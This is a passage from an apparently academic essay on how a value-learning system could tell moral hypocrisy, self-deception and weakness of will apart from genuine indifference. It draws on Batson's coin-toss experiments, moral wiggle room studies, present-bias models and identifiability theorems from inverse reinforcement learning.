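Drawing on this work, Batson wrote in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) that there was considerable evidence for moral hypocrisy and very little for moral integrity. But cheating doesn't prove that someone puts no value on fairness.

Let b be how much more the better task is worth to a participant than the worse one. Let f be how much she values following a fair procedure, and s how much she values appearing to. If she tosses the coin in private and loses, her options are worth

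keep to the result: f + s

take the better task anyway: b + s

She gets s either way, so cheating shows only that f is smaller than b. A woman who would give up ten minutes for fairness, but not fifteen, would cheat in this experiment just as someone with f = 0 would.

A coin she cannot rig is more informative. She chooses between taking the better task openly, which is worth b, and an honest toss, which is worth b/2 + f + s. She should toss the coin if f + s is greater than b/2.

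Lönnqvist and colleagues tried both kinds of coin in a *dictator game*, in which one person divides money between herself and someone else. Of the dictators who could fudge the result, 26 out of 64 used the coin, compared with only 4 out of 32 of those who couldn't. These figures come from separate studies, and 32 people is not many, but chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time.

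This is hard to explain if the flippers were weak-willed. A weak-willed person who doesn't foresee her weakness would use either coin, since she expects to keep to the result. One who does foresee it should prefer the coin she can't rig, for the same reason that Beth takes the long way round the doughnut shop. Neither has any reason to avoid that coin, but someone who wants both the credit for flipping and the money has a strong reason to avoid it.

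Two other findings suggest that flippers want to look good. When Batson's participants heard that the stranger would learn how the tasks had been assigned, 80% used the coin, but the stranger did no better than before. They resemble Kokotajlo's donor, who gives where people can see. A 2013 conference version of the *Moral hypocrisy* paper also reported that hypocrisy declined when people knew how common it was in that situation. This fits because flipping earns no credit if everybody expects flippers to cheat. The finding deserves less weight, though, because it comes from a fourth study that the published version leaves out, reducing the total from 320 participants to 256.

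Dictators also filled in a questionnaire about their values. Those who used the coin to look fair while cheating valued conformity highly, and those who acted with integrity valued universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people, highly. Their answers therefore helped predict whether they would cheat. A learner might benefit from asking people about a range of values, because someone who wants to look fair may not realise that agreeing with "I try to do what others expect" suggests she might cheat.

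### When the cost rises

In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) consider another possibility, which they call *overpowered integrity*. People may set out to be moral, then give up when they see what they would have to sacrifice. Batson and Thompson report evidence for both this and hypocrisy.

In one version of the experiment, participants faced electric shocks for poor performance. Only 30% then used the coin, and all participants took the better task. If they had only wanted to seem fair, the threat should not have changed how many flipped, because a rigged toss guarantees the better task however bad the other one is. The fall from 50% to 30% suggests that some people who flip when little is at stake feel bound by the result, so they avoid flipping when losing would hurt. The groups in these experiments were often small, though, and a 20-point change in a small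 group could easily be luck.

Even if self-interest really does overpower people's moral motives, this is not always weakness of will. The students who took the better task said that doing so was not moral, but they did not call it a mistake. A person can judge that flipping the coin is the moral option and that, all things considered, avoiding a shock matters more. She would be acting on her judgment, with f greater than zero and less than b. To show weakness of will, an experimenter would need her to say, before or after choosing, that she ought to keep to the toss despite the shocks.

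### Deceiving oneself

Participants who cheated thought better of themselves than those who took the task openly, which would be strange if they were only trying to impress other people. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson et al., 1999) looked for two ways they might be deceiving themselves.

People might have been vague about which side of the coin meant what, so the researchers labelled one side as assigning the better task to the participant and the other as assigning it to the stranger. The results were as lopsided as before.

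Participants might also have avoided comparing what they did with what they thought was right. To test this, the researchers hung a mirror in the room, a standard way of making people more aware of themselves. The bias in the coin results disappeared, and fewer of those who didn't use the coin took the better task (62%).

The mirror didn't add a witness or make the better task less attractive. If it changed only what participants paid attention to, they valued fairness enough to accept the dull task when they had fairness in mind. They would have failed in the same way as the person who guides a robot arm carefully around the table but forgets about the laptop, and a learner should give f a substantial value. Someone who cared only about her reputation would have had no reason to behave differently in front of a mirror, unless it made her feel watched.

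But in another study in the same paper, where the experimenters did not mention a moral standard beforehand, the mirror no longer made people fairer. It made them adjust the standard to suit their behaviour. Sie reports that four participants said the most moral thing was to take the better task oneself, an answer that had not come up in earlier trials. A learner that asked them about fairness after they had chosen would have found that their answers matched their behaviour, and so would have learned nothing more from the answers. But that condition had only about 14 participants. If the mirror results held up, they would change how a learner should interpret hypocrites, so they are a good candidate for a large preregistered replication.

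A newer task-assignment study by Sun and colleagues, with 211 participants, provides some evidence about self-deception. People who had to remember a string of characters while deciding were less likely to be hypocrites. Weakness of will would predict more cheating, because a distracted person has less capacity to resist temptation. Sun and colleagues suggest that distraction leaves people less able to rationalise what they are doing. In the same study, people cheated slightly more after a tiring task had used up their self-control, as the weakness account would predict, but this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

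Dong and colleagues tried to improve participants' view of themselves, for example by having them recall someone else's bad behaviour. Participants who felt morally superior were less likely to openly take the shorter task, especially if being moral was important to their identity. They were no less likely to cheat once they had chosen to use the coin, so feeling virtuous seems to have made them want to appear moral.

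### Choosing not to know

People can also be unfair without breaking any rule they have accepted, by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked whether generosity in experiments is evidence that people care about the outcome. In their basic game, a dictator chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for another person, or $5 for each. Most people chose $5 each, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the experiment.

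In another version, the dictator knows that she will get $6 or $5 but doesn't know which option is better for the other person. The other person's payoffs are equally likely to be the usual ones or swapped, and if they are swapped, the $6 option is better for both. She can find out for free by clicking a button. Many people didn't click, and they behaved less generously.

A fixed concern for the other person can't explain this if the dictator is perfectly rational. Suppose she values each dollar the other person gets at w dollars of her own. She picks the even split in the basic game only if 4w is greater than 1. But then clicking is worth (4w − 1)/2 dollars to her, because half the time it will lead her to switch. So if she chooses the even split when she knows the payoffs, she should also want to click when they are hidden.

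Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, confirmed the result with a double-blind design and controls for other explanations. Because the experimenter could not tell who had made which choice, concern for reputation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Many later experiments have also found the effect. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, analysed 33,603 decisions and report that 40% of participants avoided easily obtained information and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. They describe this kind of ignorance as an excuse to be selfish.

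But those two averages do not prove that people were looking for an excuse. Suppose a noisily rational dictator has w = 0.5 and, measuring utility in dollars, α = 1. When she knows the payoffs, she chooses the even split 73% of the time. When she has to click to see them, knowing them is worth only about 0.56 to her, so she doesn't click 36% of the time. If the payoffs are the usual ones, she chooses the even split 56% of the time overall, a fall of 17 points. Her concern for the other person hasn't changed, and she isn't avoiding the information to give herself an excuse.

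An experimenter could separate carelessness from avoidance by increasing the possible harm to the other person. A dictator who cares about others but is careless would click more often, because the information is worth more to her, while one who wants an excuse would have more reason to avoid it. The distinction matters because a learner would put the careless dictator's w at 0.5, but would have to explain why the avoider acts on a concern when confronted with it and yet takes trouble not to be confronted.

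In a third version, two dictators choose for the same person, who gets the worse outcome only if both choose it. Marginal Revolution reports that each was much more likely to choose selfishly. Nobody could single out either dictator for blame, though either could have prevented the bad outcome alone. Each choice also affected the outcome less often, so carelessness could explain part of the result. Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when their peers share it. A learner that watched a whole group of such people might mistake their shared excuse for a fact.

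### Double standards and moral credit

Two related findings have held up less well than the coin result. In a 2007 study of 76 participants, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people judge a selfish assignment of tasks more leniently when a member of their own group makes it. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue"*, repeated the experiment with 610 people and then, using political parties as the groups, with another 606. The original findings did not replicate. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

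The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes two experiments on how people judge the fairness of their own group and of others. In the first, people belonged to groups with meaningless labels, based on whether they had supposedly overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. They generally thought members of the other group had assigned tasks as fairly as they themselves had, and only those who identified strongly with their own group favoured it. In the second, people judged political opponents less fair than allies, however strong their own affiliation was.

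A learner that asks people to rank strangers' conduct may get fairly even-handed answers, provided that the strangers don't belong to the opposing political party.

*Moral licensing* is the idea that doing something good makes people feel free to do something bad. If the effect were strong, a learner would have to treat each good deed as a sign that worse conduct will follow. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people given a chance to choose an outstanding black or female job candidate were afterwards more willing to express preferences that looked prejudiced. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, tested this again with 932 people. The effect was close to zero for race (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations) and ran in the opposite direction for gender (−0.50 to −0.38). They also review failed replications of other licensing results, such as the claim that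 people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, think the effect may depend on an audience. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when somebody was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. This makes sense if people are managing a reputation, since a good deed that nobody saw can't offset later bad behavior in other people's eyes. But the analysis compares experiments that also differed in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned participants to be watched. Xiao and colleagues ran their replication online, so it does not contradict this explanation.

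### Whether anyone owed the stranger a toss

Sie accepts most of Batson's results but doubts that his participants did anything wrong. She imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and notices an expensive bracelet within reach. If another helper kneels at the same moment and sees it too, the two have equal claims, and grabbing it would be awkward. If the other helper is still hurrying over, the first has no duty to toss a coin for it. Tossing one would be kind, but most people would not feel obliged to do it.

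Batson's participant is arguably like the helper who got there first, since luck gave her the choice and the stranger doesn't know about it. She agrees that an equal chance is fairest because the experimenters brought up fairness and told her what other people had said. On this reading, the experiment creates the principle she then violates, and a learner that recorded "she values equal chances" would be wrong even before she touched the coin.

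Sie also draws a different conclusion from the self-deception. If participants only wanted to appear moral, they would have no reason to deceive themselves. She thinks they care about morality so much that calling something "the moral thing to do" leads them to misread their own motives. This is plausible for the people who rated themselves highly after cheating, but it fits less well with Lönnqvist's dictators, who avoided the coin once they could no longer fudge the result. Lönnqvist and colleagues took that as a sign that hypocrites do not deceive themselves.

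The two could be compatible, since a person can avoid a situation without admitting to herself why. Someone who avoids an honest coin flip, for example, may never think, "I would have cheated." More recently, *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) found that people who blame others for what they do themselves make less effort to help others, but it leaves open whether their moral intentions are genuine.

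### Two draws that look the same

None of these experiments gave people a choice between a draw they could rig and one they couldn't. Suppose a participant must either toss a coin in private and report the result, or let a machine make the draw and assign the tasks. Nobody else will ever know which method she used, so both make her look equally fair. The experimenter asks some participants to choose on the spot and others a week in advance.

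| What she is like | Choice on the spot | Choice a week in advance | What a learner should infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only to seem fair | Private coin | Private coin | She values the appearance of fairness, and f is zero |
| Wants to be fair and foresees temptation | Depends on how strong the temptation already is | Machine, even at a small cost | f is large, and her planner is at fault |
| Wants to be fair and doesn't foresee temptation | Either | Either | f may be large, but her choice of method does not reveal it |
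| Cares about fairness, but less than about the better task | Private coin | Private coin | f is between zero and b |

The first and last rows look alike, so the experimenter would also have to vary b. If the two tasks took 19 and 20 minutes, a participant who cared a little about fairness would accept losing a minute, while one who wanted only to seem fair would still cheat to save it. Putting a mirror in half of the rooms would help identify the self-deceivers, who should pick the private coin and, if the 1999 result is sound, report it honestly when a mirror is present.

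If a learner treated every cheat as the first type, it would help her disguise the cheating, perhaps by drafting an explanation of why the dull task suits her colleague. If it treated every cheat as the second type, it would let the machine assign the tasks and expect her to welcome this. Existing experiments suggest that both types exist, along with many people who take the better task and say so. For this last group, the learner can interpret what people do without worrying about whether they hold the moral values they profess.

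## Whether weakness can be told apart from indifference in behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a learner that has no information about how a person plans. Suppose instead that the learner is given exactly how much a smoker overweights the present and whether he expects to give in, so that it only has to infer how much he minds the harm. It still can't infer this from a complete record of his evenings, because a man who minds a great deal and gives in can smoke exactly as often as a man who doesn't mind at all.

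### Four smokers with the same evenings

The earlier smoker has β = 0.5, δ = 1 and α = 1. He gets 5.39 of pleasure from a cigarette, suffers 8 of harm later and smokes on 80% of evenings. Adding x to the pleasure and 2x to the harm does not change how often he chooses to smoke on the evening itself, because he halves the harm and the two additions cancel out. All four men below have β = 0.5.

| Pleasure now | Harm later | Worth of a cigarette on Friday evening | Worth without present bias | Chance of ruling it out if he decides on Monday |
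|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 33% |
| 2.39 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 45% |
| 5.39 | 8 | 1.39 | −2.61 | 79% |
| 11.39 | 20 | 1.39 | −8.61 | 99% |

Without present bias, the first two men would still rather smoke and the other two would rather not. Only their decisions on Monday would tell them apart.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their term for a planner is a *behavioural model*, and they study noisily rational versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents from the gym example, which differ only in how they calculate the value of an action, Q. (Sophistication needs a rule for ties, because a man may care today about a choice that will leave him indifferent tomorrow. Skalse and Abate assume that he picks at random among tied actions.)

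They then ask which changes to the reward function R leave the policy unchanged. If T is the set of all these changes, the behavioural model *determines R up to T*, just as a list of the differences in altitude between towns determines their altitudes up to adding the same number to all of them. How much the ambiguity matters depends on which changes T contains.

For the naive and sophisticated agents, T contains every change that subtracts a single number, Φ(s), from the value of all the actions in a state s:

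Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

The noisily rational rule depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so these changes don't affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that Φ can be any function, because some reward function produces each one. They leave the exact set for the resolute agent as an open problem.

A consistent discounter's behaviour leaves a similar ambiguity about his reward. This ambiguity never changes which action is best for someone who discounts as he does, but it can when the learned reward is used with a different discount function. In an example from their proofs, a person can end the episode at once or enter a chain of states in which he has nothing more to decide. Suppose we add x to the reward for ending at once and x/d(t) to the reward t steps along the chain, where d(t) is the weight he gives to that delay. If he discounts hyperbolically with k = 1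 and t is 3, then d(t) is 1/4, so adding 1 to the immediate reward requires adding 4 to the later one. Both routes are now worth 1 more to him, so he behaves as before. Without discounting, however, the long route gains 3 relative to the short one, and a large enough x, positive or negative, can make either route the better one.

Observing a demonstrator's behaviour does not determine even what a consistent planner with his values would do. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function the demonstrator has, another produces identical behaviour but has a different best policy under consistent discounting. This holds in every environment where his actions affect which states he reaches before the end. The only exception is when the consistent planner's discount factor γ equals the weight the demonstrator gives to a delay of one step. With k = 1, that planner would halve the value of rewards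 for each step of delay.

Their results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Without some such limit, hyperbolic discounting can make an endless series of small pleasures infinitely valuable, because the weights 1/(1 + kt) add up to infinity. Even if episodes are certain to end eventually, sophisticated agents can behave strangely when there is no fixed limit. In another of the paper's examples, a person can take a small treat, after which he almost always gets the same choice again, or set off towards a large prize about 30 steps away. If he expects to go on taking treats, setting off is worth 3.3 and another treat 3.0, so he should set off. If he expects to set off next time, taking one more treat first is worth 4.1, so he should wait. The only policy he can correctly foresee and still want to follow is to choose at random, which a learner could easily mistake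 for noise. He is in much the same position as Holton's smoker, who always means to stop after the next cigarette.

The theorem holds even for rational people. The choices of a consistent discounter with γ = 0.9 leave the same kind of ambiguity about what he should do with γ = 0.99. An assistant designed only to serve the smoker as he is on Friday evenings would need no more than the record of those evenings. The ambiguity matters because a learner that treats present bias as a fault has to work out what the smoker would do without that bias.

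The theorem also doesn't imply that the rival reward functions are equally plausible. A learner might rule out the last man in the table because it doubts that anyone gets 11.39 of pleasure from a cigarette. But that judgment would come from its prior, as with the walker who passed the doughnut shop, and observing more evenings wouldn't have helped.

### When the discounting is unknown too

Economists studying the same problem usually don't know how heavily a person discounts the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, consider someone who makes choices over two periods, has correct expectations about the future and has tastes that vary at random. Once an economist assumes a discount factor, a distribution for the random tastes and the utility of one option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the choices. This holds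 for any discount factor, including zero. So a person who plans carefully behaves exactly like some other person who ignores the future and happens to enjoy the choices a careful planner would make.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* extends this result to sophisticated agents with present bias. If the utility of one option is fixed at zero, then for every pair of β and δ, exactly one utility function fits the choices. For example, the third smoker's evening choices would also fit a man with no present bias who also puts the harm at 8 but gets 9.39 of pleasure from each cigarette.

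To make progress, economists use an *exclusion restriction*, which is an assumption that something changes a person's future prospects without changing what an option is worth to him today. Suppose the smoker's employer announces a holiday for anyone who passes a nicotine test next month. Tonight's cigarette is as enjoyable as last night's, so if he smokes less, the reason must be the weight he gives to next month. If abstaining tonight adds 2 to the value he can expect next month, then

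change in log odds of abstaining = βδ · 2

If the log odds rise by 1, βδ is 0.5. The learner has to assume that the announcement has no other effect on the evening. This estimate would be wrong if, say, his colleagues also started to frown at people who smoke.

The holiday reveals the product βδ but not β and δ separately. He might have β = 0.5 and δ = 1, which would make him present-biased, or β = 1 and δ = 0.5, which would make him consistent but very impatient. A learner that corrects β as a weakness and respects δ as a taste would treat the two cases differently. A prize two periods away can in principle distinguish them, because its weight, βδ², is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

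The calculation is harder in practice because a sophisticated person also allows for what his later selves will do. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* shows that each exclusion restriction becomes a polynomial equation in β and δ. Two equations usually have a finite number of solutions, but the maximum grows with the number of periods. For a ten-period problem with restrictions in the first two periods, the maximum is 9 × 8 = 72 pairs of β and δ, each with its own utility function. The paper also finds that realistic amounts of data give a precise estimate of βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately, because the two play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations.

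Other economists get more precise answers by making stronger assumptions. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that for sophisticated agents with a fixed deadline, changes in their choices over time can identify β, δ and the utilities exactly. This presumably requires their tastes to stay the same as the deadline approaches, and Magnac and Thesmar class such stability as an exclusion restriction too. Abbring and Daljord (2018) find that even for people with no present bias, a restriction on today's utility can leave more than one possible discount factor.

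Two applications to health suggest that present bias is common, though both depend on such assumptions. *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2010) used women's decisions about mammograms and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. However, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions*, the published version's main identification claim is void and its proof is incorrect, although the model may still be identifiable. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* used data from an insecticide-treated bed net programme in rural Orissa, India, and estimated that just over two-thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent. Its method can pin down the preferences of consistent and sophisticated people, but it can only narrow the range for naive people, who most need a learner's help.

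### Paying to remove a temptation

An exclusion restriction measures how much someone cares about the future, but the distinctive feature of present bias is that preferences reverse. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* therefore recommends looking for reversals directly, and suggests that a person's willingness to limit his own later options, as with the binding gym contract, may be more promising evidence.

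The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on choices of this kind. In their model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. Someone who is never tempted can't gain from a shorter menu, because he can ignore whatever he doesn't want. For everyone else, each option x has two scores: u(x), how good he judges it to be in advance, and v(x), how tempting it is. When the time comes he picks the option with the highest u + v. The value of a menu A to him is

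U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

with both maximums taken over the options in A. If he gives in to the strongest temptation, the v terms cancel and he is left with its u. If he resists, he gets the better option but loses something in the struggle.

Suppose abstaining scores 0 for both u and v, and ignore noise.

| Smoker | u of a cigarette | v of a cigarette | What he does on the evening | Value of a menu with cigarettes | Most he would pay for a menu without them |
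|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind the harm | 1.39 | 0 | Smokes | 1.39 | Nothing |
| Minds and gives in | −2.61 | 4 | Smokes | −2.61 | 2.61 |
| Minds and resists | −2.61 | 2 | Abstains | −2 | 2 |

The first two men spend their evenings the same way, but we can tell them apart by the menus they choose. The last man never smokes, so a record of his conduct contains no sign of weakness, yet he would pay to avoid the effort of resisting. Discounting alone can't explain that, since a sophisticated discounter who knew he would abstain would pay nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer's model represents something close to the effort that Holton calls willpower.

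### Why refusing a contract proves little

A *commitment contract* lets people act on such preferences, for example by agreeing to pay a fine if they smoke. But a weak-willed person will sign one only if he foresees his weakness.

If any fine falls due later, the third smoker in the first table halves that too. Again ignoring noise, a sophisticated version of him knows that Friday's pull will be 1.39, agrees to a fine of 3, and abstains. A naive version thinks on Monday that on Friday he will weigh the full 8 against the 5.39. He expects to abstain without the contract, so he turns it down as unnecessary, and then smokes. A learner that took his refusal as a sign of indifference would be wrong. If most weak-willed people are like the naive version, few will sign, even if many want to stop.

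Someone who half understands his weakness can do worse than either. Suppose he expects to have β = 0.65 on Friday. He predicts a pull of only 5.39 − 5.2 = 0.19 and agrees to a fine of 1, which he thinks is more than enough. On Friday the real pull is 1.39 and the fine counts for only 0.5, so he smokes and pays. Signing was a mistake, because the contract cost him money and didn't stop him smoking, but it was still good evidence that he wanted to abstain.

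People who don't want to stop may also sign. With noise at α = 1, the indifferent man in the first table would accept a free and unbreakable ban on Friday's cigarette 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the weak-willed man, so a signature multiplies the odds of weakness by only 2.4. If signing also involved an immediate loss of 2, the rates would fall to 6% and 33%, and a signature would multiply the odds by about 5. This loss would make each signature more informative, but two-thirds of the sophisticated men who want to stop wouldn't sign.

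More choices of the same kind can reduce the effect of noise, but they can't rule out that the man likes signing. Suppose the indifferent man gets 2 units of satisfaction from the act of signing, perhaps because it pleases his wife. A free ban is then worth −0.7 + 2 = 1.3 to him on Monday, the same as to the weak-willed man, and both smoke 80% of the time on Friday if they haven't signed. Skalse and Abate's theorem also applies to this larger set of choices, so adding Monday's decision has replaced the ambiguity about why he smokes with one about why he signs. To remove it, the learner must assume that a contract appeals to him only through its effect on Friday, which is another exclusion restriction.

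An experimenter can test this assumption, which makes it easier to defend than most. She could offer the man the contract in private, or offer him one that bans something he never does, such as smoking cigars. If he signs because he enjoys signing, he will sign that one too.

### Changing what the person faces

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask a related question about people who misperceive the results of their choices. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that each succeed with some unknown probability, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. A user with a *static* bias misperceives results at a fixed rate. If he remembers 40% of his bad meals as good ones, a restaurant that is good half the time will seem good 70% of the time. He will behave exactly like an unbiased person at a restaurant that really is good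 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two apart from their choices alone if both start with the same beliefs. In their simulations, classifiers that had seen up to 800 choices were right only half the time.

The observer can do better by interfering if the user has confirmation bias. In this model, that means the more he trusts an option, the more of its failures he perceives as successes. The observer makes a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations with a strong bias, the observer could tell the two types apart almost perfectly after 16 rounds if it could also dictate the user's choices, and after 27 if it had to wait for him to choose the option. The slower method caused unbiased users about 10 failures instead of 16.

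The same intervention can fail to reveal a static bias. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures will react to forced failures just as an unbiased person would. The results come from simulated users with distorted beliefs, not from weak-willed people. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that no real user would tolerate 16 failures in a row, and they think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

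An assistant could test for weakness of will without deceiving anyone by agreeing with the smoker that any cigarettes he orders will arrive an hour later. If an hour is long enough to count as "later" for him, his present bias applies equally to the pleasure and the harm. The weak-willed man would then order on 21% of evenings and the indifferent man on 67%, although both would smoke on 80% if the packet were already on the table. The delay lets the assistant observe a choice made in advance every evening, and it works on naive people as well as sophisticated ones.

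### Three kinds of choice

To tell whether a particular smoker is weak or indifferent, a learner would want to see what he decides on Monday to do on Friday, what he does on Friday when nothing holds him to that decision, and whether he would pay on Monday to have no cigarettes available on Friday.

| Smoker | Binding choice made on Monday, free of charge | Choice on Friday evening | Pays to have no cigarettes available |
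|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind the harm | Smoke | Smoke | No |
| Weak-willed and knows it | Abstain | Smoke | Yes |
| Weak-willed and doesn't know it | Abstain | Smoke | No |
| Tempted but resists | Abstain | Abstain | Yes |
| Wants to look as if he is quitting | Abstain if somebody will know | Smoke | Only if somebody will know |

No single column is enough to tell all the men apart. Friday's choices don't distinguish the indifferent man from the weak-willed ones, and an offer to remove the cigarettes for a price doesn't distinguish him from the man who overestimates his own willpower. The free binding choice does distinguish those two, if it is made in private. Each choice also needs to be repeated, because a single choice is noisy.

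The method depends on finding a time when the smoker isn't already tempted. If he smokes only on Friday evenings, the learner can ask him on Monday. But someone who smokes every hour may have a craving whenever the learner asks, so his choices in advance could look just like his choices on the spot. He would then appear in the first row of the table however much he wanted to stop.

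## What a wrong model of the failing costs

No model of human weakness is exact, so even a learner that can watch a smoker on both Mondays and Fridays will get his present bias slightly wrong. The size of the error matters to the smoker because a large enough one would lead the learner to conclude that he would rather smoke.

The man with β = 0.5 gets 5.39 of pleasure and 8 of harm from each cigarette, so on Friday evening one seems worth 1.39 to him. A learner that knows the pleasure but has to infer the harm will infer 4/β, where β is the value it assumes, because that reproduces the 1.39.

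| β that the learner assumes | Harm it infers | Worth of a cigarette without present bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | −4.61 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 8 | −2.61 |
| 0.7 | 5.71 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 |

The conclusion reverses at about β = 0.74, which leaves a fair margin for error. The margin is smaller for the man who gets 2.39 of pleasure and suffers 2 of harm. Without present bias he would still prefer to smoke, by 0.39, but a learner that assumed β = 0.4 would estimate −0.11. People close to indifference are the easiest to misjudge, although each mistake also matters less to them.

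Every row of the table predicts that he smokes on 80% of evenings, so the learner's forecasts give it no warning.

### Nine days to do one task

Sometimes there is evidence that the model is wrong, but the learner misreads it. Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in a 2017 essay. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later gets a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She waits eight days and works on the ninth. The learner has to infer R, and in particular whether it exceeds 1.

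They compared a learner that allowed only for random errors with one that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the random-error learner was very confident that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finished it, that learner's average estimate of R returned to only slightly above its starting value. The discounting learner never became confident that she didn't care.

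A simplified example shows why a learner that allows for random errors still infers that Alice probably doesn't care about the paper. Suppose she either cares about it or doesn't, and either chooses carefully or tosses a coin each day. The learner gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. If Alice chooses carefully, she makes the better choice 9,999 times in 10,000. If she also cares about the paper, the better choice is to work on the first day, since delay gains her nothing, so a few days of waiting practically rule out this combination. If she chooses carefully but doesn't care about the paper, she would almost certainly wait for six days, while a coin-tosser would do so one time in 64. The probability that Alice cares falls to 1.5% after six days of waiting and 0.4% after eight.

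Then she does the work, which a careful Alice who doesn't care would hardly ever do. The only plausible explanation left is that she is a coin-tosser, and coin-tossers behave the same way whether or not they care, so the probability that Alice cares returns to 49%. From seeing her meet the deadline, the learner has learned only that she is erratic.

Discounting explains the whole sequence without any noise. Suppose Alice is naive, has k = 1 and gets the reward one day after she works. If R is 2.5 and we ignore the tiny cost of delay, then

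working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33

so every day she plans to start tomorrow. On the ninth day the alternative is to get nothing, and she works. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this behaviour. With k = 3, the range would be 4 to 7. A learner with the wrong k would therefore misjudge how much Alice cares, but not whether she does, because the lower limit is 1 + k and always exceeds the cost of the work.

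An assistant that used the random-error model to tidy her calendar on the seventh day would have deleted the deadline.

Longer plans make such mistakes harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small errors elsewhere could bring it below 99%, and comparing the models' accuracy would then favour the wrong account of her values. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100.

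### Learning the failing from data

Allowing for discounting helps only if discounting caused the failure. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

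Nobody has a full list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn from behaviour how a demonstrator plans. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two modest sets of them. Both include the assumption that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. Because this doesn't rule out a demonstrator who hates everything he pursues, one set adds that the learner knows the true rewards in some of the tasks, and the other adds that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

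The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. When the researchers knew the rewards for 7,000 tasks, they trained the network on those tasks, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in 1,000 more. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

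The demonstrators were programs moving around small grids. One was unbiased, one was a naive discounter, one was a sophisticated discounter, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. Each had a version with random errors and a version without. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards.

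| Demonstrator | Network assumes no errors | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns the planner from known rewards | Exact planner for an unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Naive discounter with random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
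| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Without known rewards, the average was still about 85%, but that score depended on starting from a near-perfect planner. Without that step, it fell to around zero, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

The network also planned imprecisely. For the unbiased demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known facts about human bias, though better networks could change this.

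The exact planner's 96.1% for the naive discounter is more surprising, because that planner did not account for discounting. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfection can work so well here because a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square shows the learner where it is. The smoker gives much less of this help, since he mostly ends up with the cigarette.

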